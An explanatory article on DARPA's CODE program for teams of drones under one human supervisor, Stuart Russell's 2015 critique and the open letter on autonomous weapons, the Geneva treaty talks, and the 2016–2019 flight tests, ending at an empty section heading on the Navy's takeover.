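# DARPA's CODE drone-teaming program and the debate over autonomous weapons

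## DARPA's plan, 2014–2016: one person supervising a team of drones

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ran from 2014 to 2019. Its contractors wrote software that lets several unmanned aircraft work as a team under one human supervisor, and keep working when an enemy jams their radio link to the supervisor. DARPA wanted such teams to find and attack targets, among other tasks, which is why the program figures in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015 the AI researcher Stuart Russell cited it in *Nature* as a sign of how such weapons would be used. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what the supervisor decides and what the aircraft may do when they lose contact. DARPA published much more about the supervisor's job than about the limits on a team that has lost contact.

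DARPA is the arm of the US Defense Department that pays for high-risk military research, mostly through contracts with companies and universities. CODE belonged to its Tactical Technology Office, which invests in new platforms, weapons and related systems (DARPA, 2014). The program grew out of an earlier program called Manned-Unmanned Collaborative Autonomy, and first appears under its own name in DARPA's yearly budget document, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014).

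A *denied environment* is an area where an enemy jams or blocks radio links, satellite navigation or access by aircraft. *Collaborative autonomy* is the ability of several unmanned aircraft to share data, divide tasks and coordinate actions under one person's supervision. That person, the *mission commander*, sets the team's objectives and approves or changes its plans while the radio link works. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, defines two terms used in the debate over autonomous weapons. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected.

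### One crew for every aircraft

Most drones in service in 2014 needed a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls throughout the flight, plus many analysts at the other end of the data link, according to DARPA's program page, *CODE*. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had earlier put the figure at four to five human controllers for each drone then flying over Afghanistan, a rate at which ten drones would need 40 to 50 controllers.

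Relying on a remote crew also meant that the aircraft needed a constant radio link. The link usually worked over Afghanistan, but an enemy with modern jammers could cut it. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact would return to the last mission its operators had programmed. It would therefore miss a target that had moved in the meantime.

DARPA described the problem most fully in *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a January 2015 special notice that invited companies and laboratories to two technical meetings. DARPA expected future wars to involve more dangerous air defenses, contested radio frequencies and mobile targets. Drones could not react without their operators, while missiles flew without operators but could not adapt to a changing situation. Both worked alone at the front and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting data and communication.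 DARPA thought protecting the existing aircraft by traditional methods would be expensive or impossible.

In the notice, DARPA counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft for the purposes of CODE. A drone that finds a target can circle, report it, or leave the attack to others, but a cruise missile attacks by hitting the target itself. The "team members" in DARPA's documents could therefore include weapons as well as aircraft that carry weapons, and deciding where to send a member could in some cases mean deciding what to hit.

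### The April 2014 solicitation

DARPA briefed industry on 11 April 2014 and released the formal solicitation, DARPA-BAA-14-33, two weeks later. Its terms are known mainly through the trade press. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), the agency wanted research in four areas:

- autonomy for the single aircraft, meaning control of its equipment and flight path in normal conditions and when something goes wrong;
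- an interface through which a mission commander can follow several aircraft at once, define objectives, monitor progress and step in where necessary;
- autonomy for the team, including a common picture of the surroundings from which the aircraft can form joint plans;
- an open architecture, a common software framework to which different companies can add parts, that would keep the commander informed and in control despite jamming, poor communications or bad weather.

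Companies could apply on one of two tracks. System integrators, on Track A, would build the complete system, while technology developers would supply parts of it. The work would have three phases.

| Phase | Planned dates | Money for contractors | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2014 to early 2016 | $14.3 million | Analysis, architecture, design, critical technologies |
| 2 | "Early 2017" to mid-2017 | $15 million | Detailed design, demonstrations in flight |
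| 3 | Mid-2017 to end of 2018 | $25 million | Full mission capability in three series of flight tests |

The starting date given for Phase 2 is probably a mistake for early 2016. The date as written would leave a year with no work, and DARPA had awarded the main Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon by June 2016, when it published the news release *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016).

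The three phases add up to $54.3 million, but the whole program cost about $125 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) and the editions of 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018 list $8.0 million for fiscal year 2014, $19.0 million for 2015, $28.5 million for 2016, $28.8 million for 2017 and $30.1 million for 2018, with another $11.0 million planned for 2019. The solicitation covered only the contractors' shares, and DARPA did not break down the yearly totals, so it is unclear how much of the difference went to aircraft, test ranges and government staff and how much to contracts that grew.

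### What a team can do that one aircraft cannot

DARPA argued for teams partly on cost. A single aircraft that carries every sensor, radio and weapon is expensive, and losing it ends the mission. Spreading those functions across several cheaper aircraft of different kinds lets a commander choose the mix a mission needs and continue if some aircraft are lost.

This works only if the aircraft help one another. DARPA gave several examples in its special notice. An aircraft with a long-range sensor can locate a target and guide a less capable aircraft until the target is within range of that aircraft's weaker sensor. Several aircraft viewing a target from different angles, or with different types of sensor, can identify it more reliably than one can; a truck that looks ordinary from the front may show a missile launcher from the side. One aircraft can relay messages to another that is out of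 the sender's radio range. An aircraft that still knows its position can help one that has lost satellite navigation find its own. A team can also protect its members by sending more aircraft than the defenders can handle.

The first four of these would be just as useful to a search-and-rescue service, but the last one and the attack functions that DARPA added in later documents make CODE a combat program.

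### How the software was meant to work

DARPA's descriptions together outline a cycle that repeats throughout the flight. Each aircraft continually assesses its own condition and surroundings and shares what it finds. Jamming limits how much data the aircraft can send by radio, so the contractors had to develop what DARPA called terse protocols. An aircraft might, for instance, send a target's type, position and direction of travel without sending the video. The software combines these reports into the common picture that DARPA had requested in its solicitation.

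The aircraft then divide up the tasks, which DARPA called "negotiating assignments". Their computers share the calculation, exchanging messages until each aircraft has a task and the tasks fit together. A common method in research on robot teams is an auction, in which each vehicle calculates how much time or fuel a task would take and the lowest bid wins. Whether CODE's contractors used this method is not public. The resulting plan goes to the mission commander as a recommendation. Once it is in force, the aircraft synchronize their actions, which can be as simple as flying in formation or as demanding as reaching a moving target at the same moment from several directions.

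When something goes wrong, the team has to plan again. Suppose four aircraft are each assigned a target, the targets are ranked by importance, and defenders shoot down the aircraft assigned to the top target. If the software kept to the old plan, the surviving aircraft would attack the three less important targets. With what DARPA's 2016 budget document called "dynamic prioritized target re-assignment", one of them would presumably take over the top target, and the least important target would not be attacked. The team could also recruit nearby friendly aircraft that had CODE software. DARPA wanted the team to be able to adapt in the same way to unplanned threats and targets, and its *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reported tests of this ability.

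By June 2016 the two teams of contractors had picked about 20 such behaviors, after trials in simulation. The news release gives no list. The 2016 budget document names eight "leading capabilities", which presumably overlap with the 20:

- navigation without GPS, with the aircraft helping one another;
- formation flight;
- simultaneous arrival at moving targets from several directions;
- reassignment of targets after losses;
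- synchronized search with several types of sensor;
- communication through relays;
- continuous tracking and identification;
- the terse protocols for sharing data and allocating tasks.

By the 2018 edition, two years later, the list had grown, and DARPA planned to demonstrate collaborative strike, jamming, battle damage assessment and carrying out missions without communications. Soldiers divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Together, the behaviors on the two lists span this sequence from beginning to end. DARPA was therefore automating more than the flying, though this does not show who gives permission at the "engage" step.

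CODE's algorithms are largely unpublished. DARPA has named the behaviors but not the rules that produce them. It has not said, for example, how aircraft resolve conflicting sensor data or how certain an identification must be before the team acts on it. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA readies program to enable unmanned aircraft to share information and work* (2014) reported before the April 2014 briefing that only the morning would be unclassified. The afternoon, for people with a secret clearance, would cover the specific capabilities DARPA wanted. Outsiders therefore have to judge CODE almost entirely by its stated functions and its tests.

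### Plays and open standards

Jean-Charles Ledé, who managed the program in these years, later summed up the concept as "play-based tactics". The idea comes from team sports, and the 2002 paper by Miller and colleagues explains it better than anything DARPA published about CODE. A quarterback calls a play, which is a short name for a goal and a range of acceptable actions for each player, and relies on the others to adapt it to the situation rather than directing their every step. Miller and colleagues worked on an earlier DARPA program that tried, in simulation, to let one person control five or more armed drones. Two of them worked at Smart Information Flow Technologies, a company that later became a CODE contractor.

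Their system stored each play as a tree of tasks. A "ground attack" had to include flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and could also include suppressing the air defenses. If the play included suppression, the software had to choose artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack as the method. The operator could fill in as much of the tree as time allowed and leave the rest to the software, but the software could not fill in some parts. It could pick the route, but a human had to specify the target.

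That last rule separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one, and in a playbook it is a design choice. A designer could also write a play in which the human names an area and a type of target and the software selects the individual targets. No public document shows how far CODE's contractors followed the 2002 system. Ledé emphasized convenience, saying that plays let one create new tactics fairly easily and go from mission to mission.

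DARPA wanted the software to be easy to move from one aircraft to another, so the contractors built on standards that the armed services already used: the Army and Navy's Future Airborne Capability Environment and Unmanned Control Segment, and the Air Force's Open Mission Systems and Common Mission Command and Control. "Open" here means that other companies can write compatible modules and that the services can add the result to aircraft they already own. The code belongs to the US government, and "open" does not mean that the public can read it.

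In the special notice, DARPA announced two meetings for the first week of March 2015. At one, its architecture team would present the framework for industry to criticize. At the other, outside inventors would each have ten minutes to pitch their technology to the system integrators, plus five minutes for questions. Because of export rules on drone technology, only US persons representing US organizations could attend the architecture meeting.

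### The commander's display and the approval setting

In a news release published with the special notice, *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), DARPA promised that one person would be able to command six or more aircraft at once. Its 2016 release describes how this would work. The commander would circle some aircraft on the display and say "This is Group 1," then circle part of the map and say "Group 1 search this area."

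In a team of six, for example, aircraft 1 and 2 might be watching a road while 3 and 4 search a valley, 5 relays messages and 6 follows a vehicle. The commander circles 1 and 2 on the display and speaks two short sentences, one naming them Group 1 and the other telling them to search a stretch of coast. The software makes the two into a sub-team and divides the coast between them, without the commander steering either aircraft. This leaves the road unwatched, so the software also has to give that task to the remaining four, perhaps to aircraft 4, which would leave 3 to search the valley alone. The display then shows the commander the new plan and its effect on the other objectives, in this case a slower search of the valley.

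According to DARPA, the software then either carries out the new plan directly or waits for the commander's approval, "depending on pre-set mission rules". People therefore decide before the flight which changes of plan will need approval during it. This choice matters much more when the new plan includes an attack than when it covers only a search of the coast. DARPA did not state publicly whether the software could ever carry out an attack plan without approval.

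DARPA's other statements suggest that a person would make the decision. In the 2015 release, the aircraft present their recommendations to a supervisor "who would approve, disapprove or direct the team to collect more data". In the 2017 budget document, DARPA planned a demonstration in which a single commander would add objectives, change flight restrictions and give "authorization to engage simulated targets". If a person authorizes each target, the team fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system.

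Other phrases are looser. The 2015 release also describes the aircraft finding targets and engaging them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement", meaning standing orders on when force is allowed. Such orders can require a human decision for every shot or permit attacks on a whole class of targets. Ledé compared the aircraft to wolves, which "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication", though in the same sentence he put them under the command of a single human supervisor.

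All of these descriptions of approval assume that the supervisor can be reached, but the program existed because that was sometimes impossible. A team that loses its link could keep searching and tracking without firing, attack only targets the commander had already approved, or attack new targets that match criteria set before takeoff. Only the last option would make the team an autonomous weapon system under the directive's definition, and DARPA's published plans neither include nor exclude that option.

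## The 2015 dispute: Stuart Russell's article and the researchers' open letter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, published a short article in *Nature* on 28 May 2015. He asked AI researchers to take a position on lethal autonomous weapon systems, meaning those that target people. In the article, he assumed that a CODE team cut off from its supervisor would go on to attack.

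Russell came to the subject in February 2013, when, as he recalled in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2022, Human Rights Watch wrote to ask him to support a campaign against "killer robots". He first suggested something more modest, a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. In April 2015 he spoke as an AI expert at a Geneva meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. The *Nature* article appeared six weeks later.

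### The argument in *Nature*

Russell first argued that autonomous weapons were feasible. Engineers already had flying platforms, machine vision, navigation, mapping and tactical decision-making, and in his view they only had to combine them. According to Russell, arms-control campaigners expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most, and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now". He considered a weapon easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while an army can accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and send three of them.

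If failures are independent, all three would fail together less than 1% of the time, but at least one would fail almost half the time. That matters a good deal if "failing" includes hitting the wrong person. Combining the parts may also have been harder than Russell implied. CODE took five years, although a single quadcopter that hunts people is much simpler than a team of aircraft cooperating under jamming.

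He then argued that two DARPA programs "foreshadow planned uses" of these weapons. One was CODE, which he described as teams of aircraft carrying out "all steps of a strike mission" where jamming makes communication with a human commander impossible. The other was Fast Lightweight Autonomy, which C4ISRNET's *DARPA project to develop UAV teaming system* (2015) had mentioned in January as a separate effort to improve drones. DARPA wanted that program's small quadcopters to fly through windows and around inside buildings at up to 20 meters per second, without a pilot or GPS.

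Russell then turned to the laws of war, which require that an attack be militarily necessary, that it distinguish combatants from civilians, and that the expected harm to civilians not be out of proportion to the military gain. He thought these judgments were difficult or impossible for the AI of 2015. For example, a program might recognize a missile launcher but be unable to weigh destroying it against the lives of a family next door.

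Russell's main worry was that, even if their AI worked well, autonomous weapons would be deployed in the millions and people would have no defense against them. He expected range, speed and payload to limit the weapons more than software would. But small flying robots are agile and hard to hit, and a very small explosive charge can kill a person at close range. Russell later put the charge at three grams, carried by a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and estimated that a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because none of them needs its own supervisor, a few people could release them all at once.

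He concluded from this that the professional societies of AI and robotics had to take a position, as physicists, chemists and biologists had done on the weapons their fields made possible. He wanted debates, ethics committees and votes by members, and regarded doing nothing as support for developing autonomous weapons. The Verge Today pointed out that he did not yet call for an outright ban.

The two DARPA programs support different parts of this argument. CODE's contractors wrote software for aircraft and missiles that US forces already owned, most of them large and expensive. The program therefore provides evidence about attacking as a team under jamming, but hardly any about cheap weapons in the millions. The quadcopters in Fast Lightweight Autonomy were much closer to the size Russell had in mind, but they carried no weapons.

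### Russell's description and DARPA's

The source of Russell's quotation, "all steps of a strike mission", is uncertain. The phrase is not in the special notice or the news release with which DARPA publicized CODE in January 2015, nor in Military & Aerospace Electronics' summary of the 2014 solicitation. The most likely source is the full text of that solicitation. The closest known DARPA wording is "CODE-enabled strike missions", which appears on its program page, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*.

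Whatever its origin, the phrase fairly summarizes what DARPA wanted. In DARPA's January release, Ledé, the program manager, said CODE aircraft would "find, track, identify and engage targets", a list that leaves out little besides assessing the damage.

Russell's claim about jamming went further than DARPA's wording at the time. In January 2015 DARPA wrote of limited bandwidth, disrupted communications and less reliance on high-bandwidth links, and in its solicitation it asked for ways to keep the commander in control despite jamming. With the terse messages DARPA planned, a human with a poor link, unlike one with no link, could still answer yes or no to a proposed target as long as a few bytes got through in each direction. But Russell was right about where the program was heading. In tests reported by DARPA (2018), teams without communications made simulated attacks on *pop-up targets*,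 which are not in the mission plan and appear during the flight.

The more serious problem is that Russell left out the human supervisor, who according to DARPA would approve or disapprove the CODE team's recommendations. His definition of lethal autonomous weapons excluded remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles for which humans make all the targeting decisions. If the supervisor approved every target, the definition would have excluded a CODE team too. But CODE's aircraft included cruise missiles, which DARPA wanted to make more adaptable. A missile that can switch targets in flight stays outside Russell's definition only if a human chooses the new target, and DARPA had not promised that a human always would.

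DARPA's documents therefore support Russell on the aim of attacking in teams under heavy jamming, but they do not show that the agency had decided to let the aircraft choose targets on their own. His careful word "foreshadow" is defensible as a prediction about where such software could lead. However, his sentence was misleading as a description of CODE in 2015 because it left out the supervisor.

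DARPA does not seem to have answered Russell publicly. A year later, DARPA (2016) still described a single person commanding a team through "target search, identification, and engagement" and did not mention the dispute.

### The open letter

Russell did ask for a ban two months after the article, when he and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the Australian research organization NICTA, presented an open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) dates the letter's release to 28 July. Communications of the ACM (2015) described Russell as one of its primary authors. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark announced in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had helped organize the letter.

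The open letter, which Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprinted, repeats parts of the *Nature* article nearly word for word, including the forecast that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". It doesn't mention CODE or DARPA, and it omits the argument about the laws of war. The signatories warned of an arms race instead. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap enough to mass-produce, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

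Dated counts show how support grew:

| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | More than 1,500 | Not given | Communications of the ACM |
| 29 July 2015 | Over 1,700 | Over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated | 2,274 | 12,904 | Portside |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | Over 17,000 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | Nearly 27,000 | Russell |

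The researchers who signed the letter included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Geoffrey Hinton. Other signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky. Signing committed them to little. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a person could develop AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack, and still consistently argue for a ban on them.

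The researchers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Many states want humans to keep meaningful control over targeting decisions, but they have never agreed on precisely what that means. The letter does not define it either, and describes autonomy only as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness was deliberate, because diplomats would need room to bargain. He admitted that "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, already sounded a lot like autonomy. Under this wording, a CODE team would probably be legal while a supervisor chose each target, and illegal if it lost contact and chose new human targets itself.

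### The objections

Many critics thought a ban could not work. Evan Ackerman, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, argued the day after the letter's release that no treaty could stop people from arming robots when a toy shop sold quadcopters for $300. Walsh replied in *Communications of the ACM* that no arms company sold blinding lasers after they were banned. The signatories also pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. They expected terrorists to get hold of weapons that major powers had mass-produced, so a ban could be useful without stopping every hobbyist.

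Blinding lasers are an easier case, however, because an inspector can recognize one, while an autonomous drone may differ from a legal drone only in its software. With CODE's approval setting, for example, the same aircraft could wait for the commander's permission on one mission and act without it on the next. Gubrud (2015), a physicist and arms-control advocate who signed the letter, had described this problem in April in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that if a weapon needs only a human to say "Go", engineers can easily modify it to work without the command. He proposed that the weapon keep an encrypted record of each human decision and the data behind it, so that others could check afterward. That could work for a state willing to hand over its records, but it would not stop a state from removing the requirement for human approval once a war had begun.

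Others argued that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Russell called this perhaps the most serious argument in their favor. American and British delegates in Geneva generally made it, saying that automated systems would identify targets faster and more precisely. Ackerman, too, thought robots might come to follow the rules of engagement better than soldiers do. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to him in *IEEE Spectrum* in August 2015. They thought it inconsistent to claim that trained soldiers of civilized countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to program robots to break them.

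Russell later added that the argument depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use drones. Suppose a weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack, but armies attack five times as often because it is cheap. Two and a half times as many civilians would die. By the time he made this point, Russell considered the emphasis on accuracy misguided on both sides. This also weakens the legal step in his *Nature* article, since machines have become better at recognizing targets. His reply is a good one, but it depends on a prediction about who would use the weapons and how often, which accuracy tests cannot settle.

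Walsh also suggested using AI's better accuracy to identify targets while a human still made the final decision. He thought this would help prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. His suggestion is close to how DARPA had said CODE would operate while the link worked.

The remaining objection was that a ban on all autonomous weapons would take away a defense that more than two dozen militaries already have. Their guns protect ships or bases and can be switched to an automatic mode when missiles arrive too quickly for a person to aim at each one. Russell and his colleagues had asked only for a ban on "offensive" weapons, and he told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, "as they don't kill anyone". His answer covers defenses against missiles and unmanned drones, but the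 same guns can also fire at aircraft with people in them. "Offensive" is also hard to apply to a drone team like CODE's, which might destroy an air-defense site to protect its own side's aircraft.

### What counts as meaningful control

Russell reported in *Nature* that nearly all the states in the Geneva talks had accepted the need for meaningful human control but had not settled what "meaningful" meant. Gubrud argued that control is not meaningful "if operators just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability". He wanted an accountable person to act deliberately every time a weapon was about to engage, choose between targets, or treat something on its sensors as the target a human had selected earlier.

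CODE's supervisor may or may not pass this test. A person who looks at a sensor image and then authorizes one attack has made a decision about that target. But if the same person approves a new plan for six aircraft with a single tap, the plan may include several target choices they have never examined. DARPA's phrase "approve or disapprove" covers both cases.

The standard also had supporters inside the US military. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook devoted a study, *Taming Killer Robots*, to defining it. The Pentagon's policy uses a different test.

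### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2015, Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British, who he thought wanted to keep their military lead. By early 2022, 30 countries supported a treaty, the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and the latest round of talks had failed.

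In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group considered banning only small weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a ban could prevent the swarms that worried Russell most while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Most of the aircraft and missiles DARPA had in mind for CODE would presumably also remain legal. Russell thought this better than nothing, but disliked it because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

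UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. That October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN in New York.

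The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gives its count of supporting states at the midpoint of the meeting. On the third day, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

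States at the UN talks did not agree on binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces the changes to the text through the last night. The planned "protocol", a treaty, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgment of motives is partisan. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the main result, which was two more years of work on a possible accord with no commitment to binding rules.

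The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference's chair said 128 states took part, and any of them can still veto the result in 2028.

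Russell predicted in 2022 that the effort would move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, or outside the UN, as happened with the landmine treaty. Supporters could adopt a treaty by either route without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

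## From flight tests to Navy ownership and later aircraft, 2016–2026

When Russell cited CODE in 2015, its contractors were still working on designs and simulations. The software flew on real aircraft in the next phase, and by late 2018 teams of drones had attacked targets in tests without live direction from their commander. The Navy took over the software in 2019, and a drone manufacturer later flew it on a jet.

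### The Lockheed Martin and Raytheon teams

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which won the main Phase 2 contracts in 2016, both gave the work to their missile divisions, Lockheed's in Orlando, Florida, and Raytheon's in Tucson, Arizona, which suits a program that counted cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft. Six other companies supported them, all of which had developed technology for CODE in Phase 1:

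- Daniel H. Wagner Associates, of Hampton, Virginia;
- Scientific Systems Company, of Woburn, Massachusetts;
- Smart Information Flow Technologies, of Minneapolis;
- Soar Technology, of Ann Arbor, Michigan;
- SRI International, of Menlo Park, California;
- Vencore Labs, doing business as Applied Communication Sciences, of Basking Ridge, New Jersey.

DARPA said only that these companies would "collaborate in various ways" with the two leaders. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to tackle second phase of DARPA CODE project* (2016), Lockheed planned to do its contract work in eight places, including Minneapolis and Ann Arbor. So Smart Information Flow Technologies and Soar Technology were probably on Lockheed's team, though they may also have worked with Raytheon.

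Lockheed's Phase 2 contract was worth $7.4 million, about half of what DARPA had planned to spend on contractors in that phase. DARPA did not give the value of Raytheon's contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon tackle DARPA project to enable cooperating UAVs*. DARPA's budget documents list $27 million for the program for 2014 and 2015 alone, so the $11.7 million that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing* gave as the total investment so far cannot be right. That figure is more likely the running total of Lockheed's contract, which would make its Phase 1 share $4.3 million. Leidos, another defense contractor, had received a similar $4.2 million for Phase 1, but DARPA did not name it among the Phase 2 companies.

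Almost nothing is known about how the two teams' software differed. Lockheed spent Phase 1 defining the system's requirements and preparing a preliminary design, and its job in Phase 2 was to "mature the algorithm suite". DARPA planned to build an initial selection of the 20 or so behaviors into two open architectures, but did not say which team would use which. Raytheon's approach is a little better documented, but only because DARPA later reported what its software did in tests.

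### First flights at China Lake

Both teams flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small propeller-driven drone, at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. They fitted it with CODE hardware and software that controlled its direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA had planned to fly one or two real aircraft at a time, together with several simulated ones, called *virtual aircraft*.

These flights mainly checked that the new software could steer a real aircraft and that the real and simulated parts of the test worked together. The engineers had to know this before testing teamwork. In DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objectives "to stand up the infrastructure". He was more cautious about collaborative autonomy, describing "promising progress". DARPA called the flights "numerous" but did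 not say how many there were or report results separately for the two teams.

In the same January 2018 announcement, DARPA chose Raytheon alone to finish the software in Phase 3. DARPA gave no reason, but it had planned since at least 2016 to continue with a single team, so the choice is not evidence that Lockheed's version had failed. Lockheed's version does not appear in the public record after that, so everything DARPA later reported about CODE's performance concerns Raytheon's version.

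### Three weeks at Yuma, 2018

The program held its most ambitious tests at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona, under a new program manager, Scott Wierzbanowski. Over three weeks of ground and flight tests, Raytheon's software ran on up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. These stood in for strike aircraft whose targets lay behind a simulated integrated air defense system, a network of radars and missile launchers that share what they detect.

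The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the White Force Network, the system that generated the simulated enemy. It allowed a real drone flying over empty desert to face simulated missiles. Presumably the network calculated whether a missile had hit an aircraft, and if it had, the rest of the team had to carry on without that aircraft.

A human mission commander gave the team its objectives and supervised it at first. The testers then degraded or cut its communications and denied it GPS, both "for extended periods", according to Wierzbanowski. The aircraft continued "without live human direction", as DARPA put it, and kept to the intent of the plan. They navigated, searched for targets, and located and engaged both planned and pop-up ones.

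This is the closest the public record comes to what Russell had predicted. Nobody can select a pop-up target individually before takeoff, because nobody knows about it yet, and a team with no link cannot ask permission when it finds one. If a team attacked a pop-up target while completely cut off, the software must have selected that target, within whatever limits people had set beforehand. DARPA's wording also allows that the commander approved some targets, since communications were sometimes only degraded. DARPA did not say how many of the simulated attacks happened with no link at all, which matters for how the Pentagon's policy would classify such a team.

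The Yuma series also tested DARPA's promise that other companies could add to the software. By then the team had built outside developers' algorithms into the current version, and DARPA had set up a government repository for the code and a laboratory for testing it.

### The final demonstration, February 2019

DARPA returned to Yuma for a last demonstration. Six Tigersharks took off one after another, and the mission team followed them and up to 14 virtual aircraft on a map in a small operations center next to the runway. In four runs, the testers switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how the aircraft would cope in poor conditions. DARPA reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS.

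The largest possible team shrank from 30 aircraft in 2018 to 20 in 2019. Simulated aircraft could outnumber real ones by up to four to one in 2018 and by more than two to one in 2019. Simulated aircraft are a fair test of the planning software, which has to divide the work among 20 members whether they are real or simulated, but a poorer test of physical effects, such as a radio signal that fades when an aircraft banks.

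### Slow drones and simulated targets

The Tigersharks were *surrogate aircraft*, cheaper and slower than the aircraft the software was meant for. DARPA put their speed and performance at about a tenth of the intended aircraft's. If the intended aircraft flew at 900 km/h, for example, the Tigershark would fly at about 90 km/h. If a team needed 20 seconds to agree on a new plan, the intended aircraft would travel 5 km in that time and the Tigershark 500 meters.

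The testers compensated by scaling the simulated threats to the Tigersharks' abilities. For example, they could shrink a missile battery's range from 50 km to 5 km. The slow drone would then take 200 seconds to cross the danger zone and reach the battery, the same time the fast aircraft would need to cover the full 50 km. This is a reasonable way to test whether the software plans quickly enough, but radios and cameras do not scale the same way. A team of fast aircraft spread over ten times the distance would also have to exchange messages through jamming over that longer distance.

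The simulated targets are a more serious limit. The Tigersharks carried real sensors, but these could not detect virtual targets such as missile launchers, so the simulation must have supplied those detections. The 2019 demonstration therefore provides little evidence on whether CODE could tell a launcher from an ordinary truck. DARPA also did not report including civilians or civilian vehicles in the scenarios. In 2015 Russell had doubted that a machine could make these judgments about targets and civilians, and the tests were not designed to find out whether one could.

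DARPA does not appear to have published how many targets the teams missed, how often they attacked the wrong one, how many aircraft the simulated defenses shot down, or how the same drones would have done without CODE. Four runs would in any case be too few to estimate an error rate reliably. A system that fails three times in ten would still complete four independent runs without a failure about a quarter of the time. The tests do show that a small team could keep coordinating after losing its link and GPS, which according to Wierzbanowski was the hardest part of the program, but they don't show how reliably it could do so.

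### The Navy takes over

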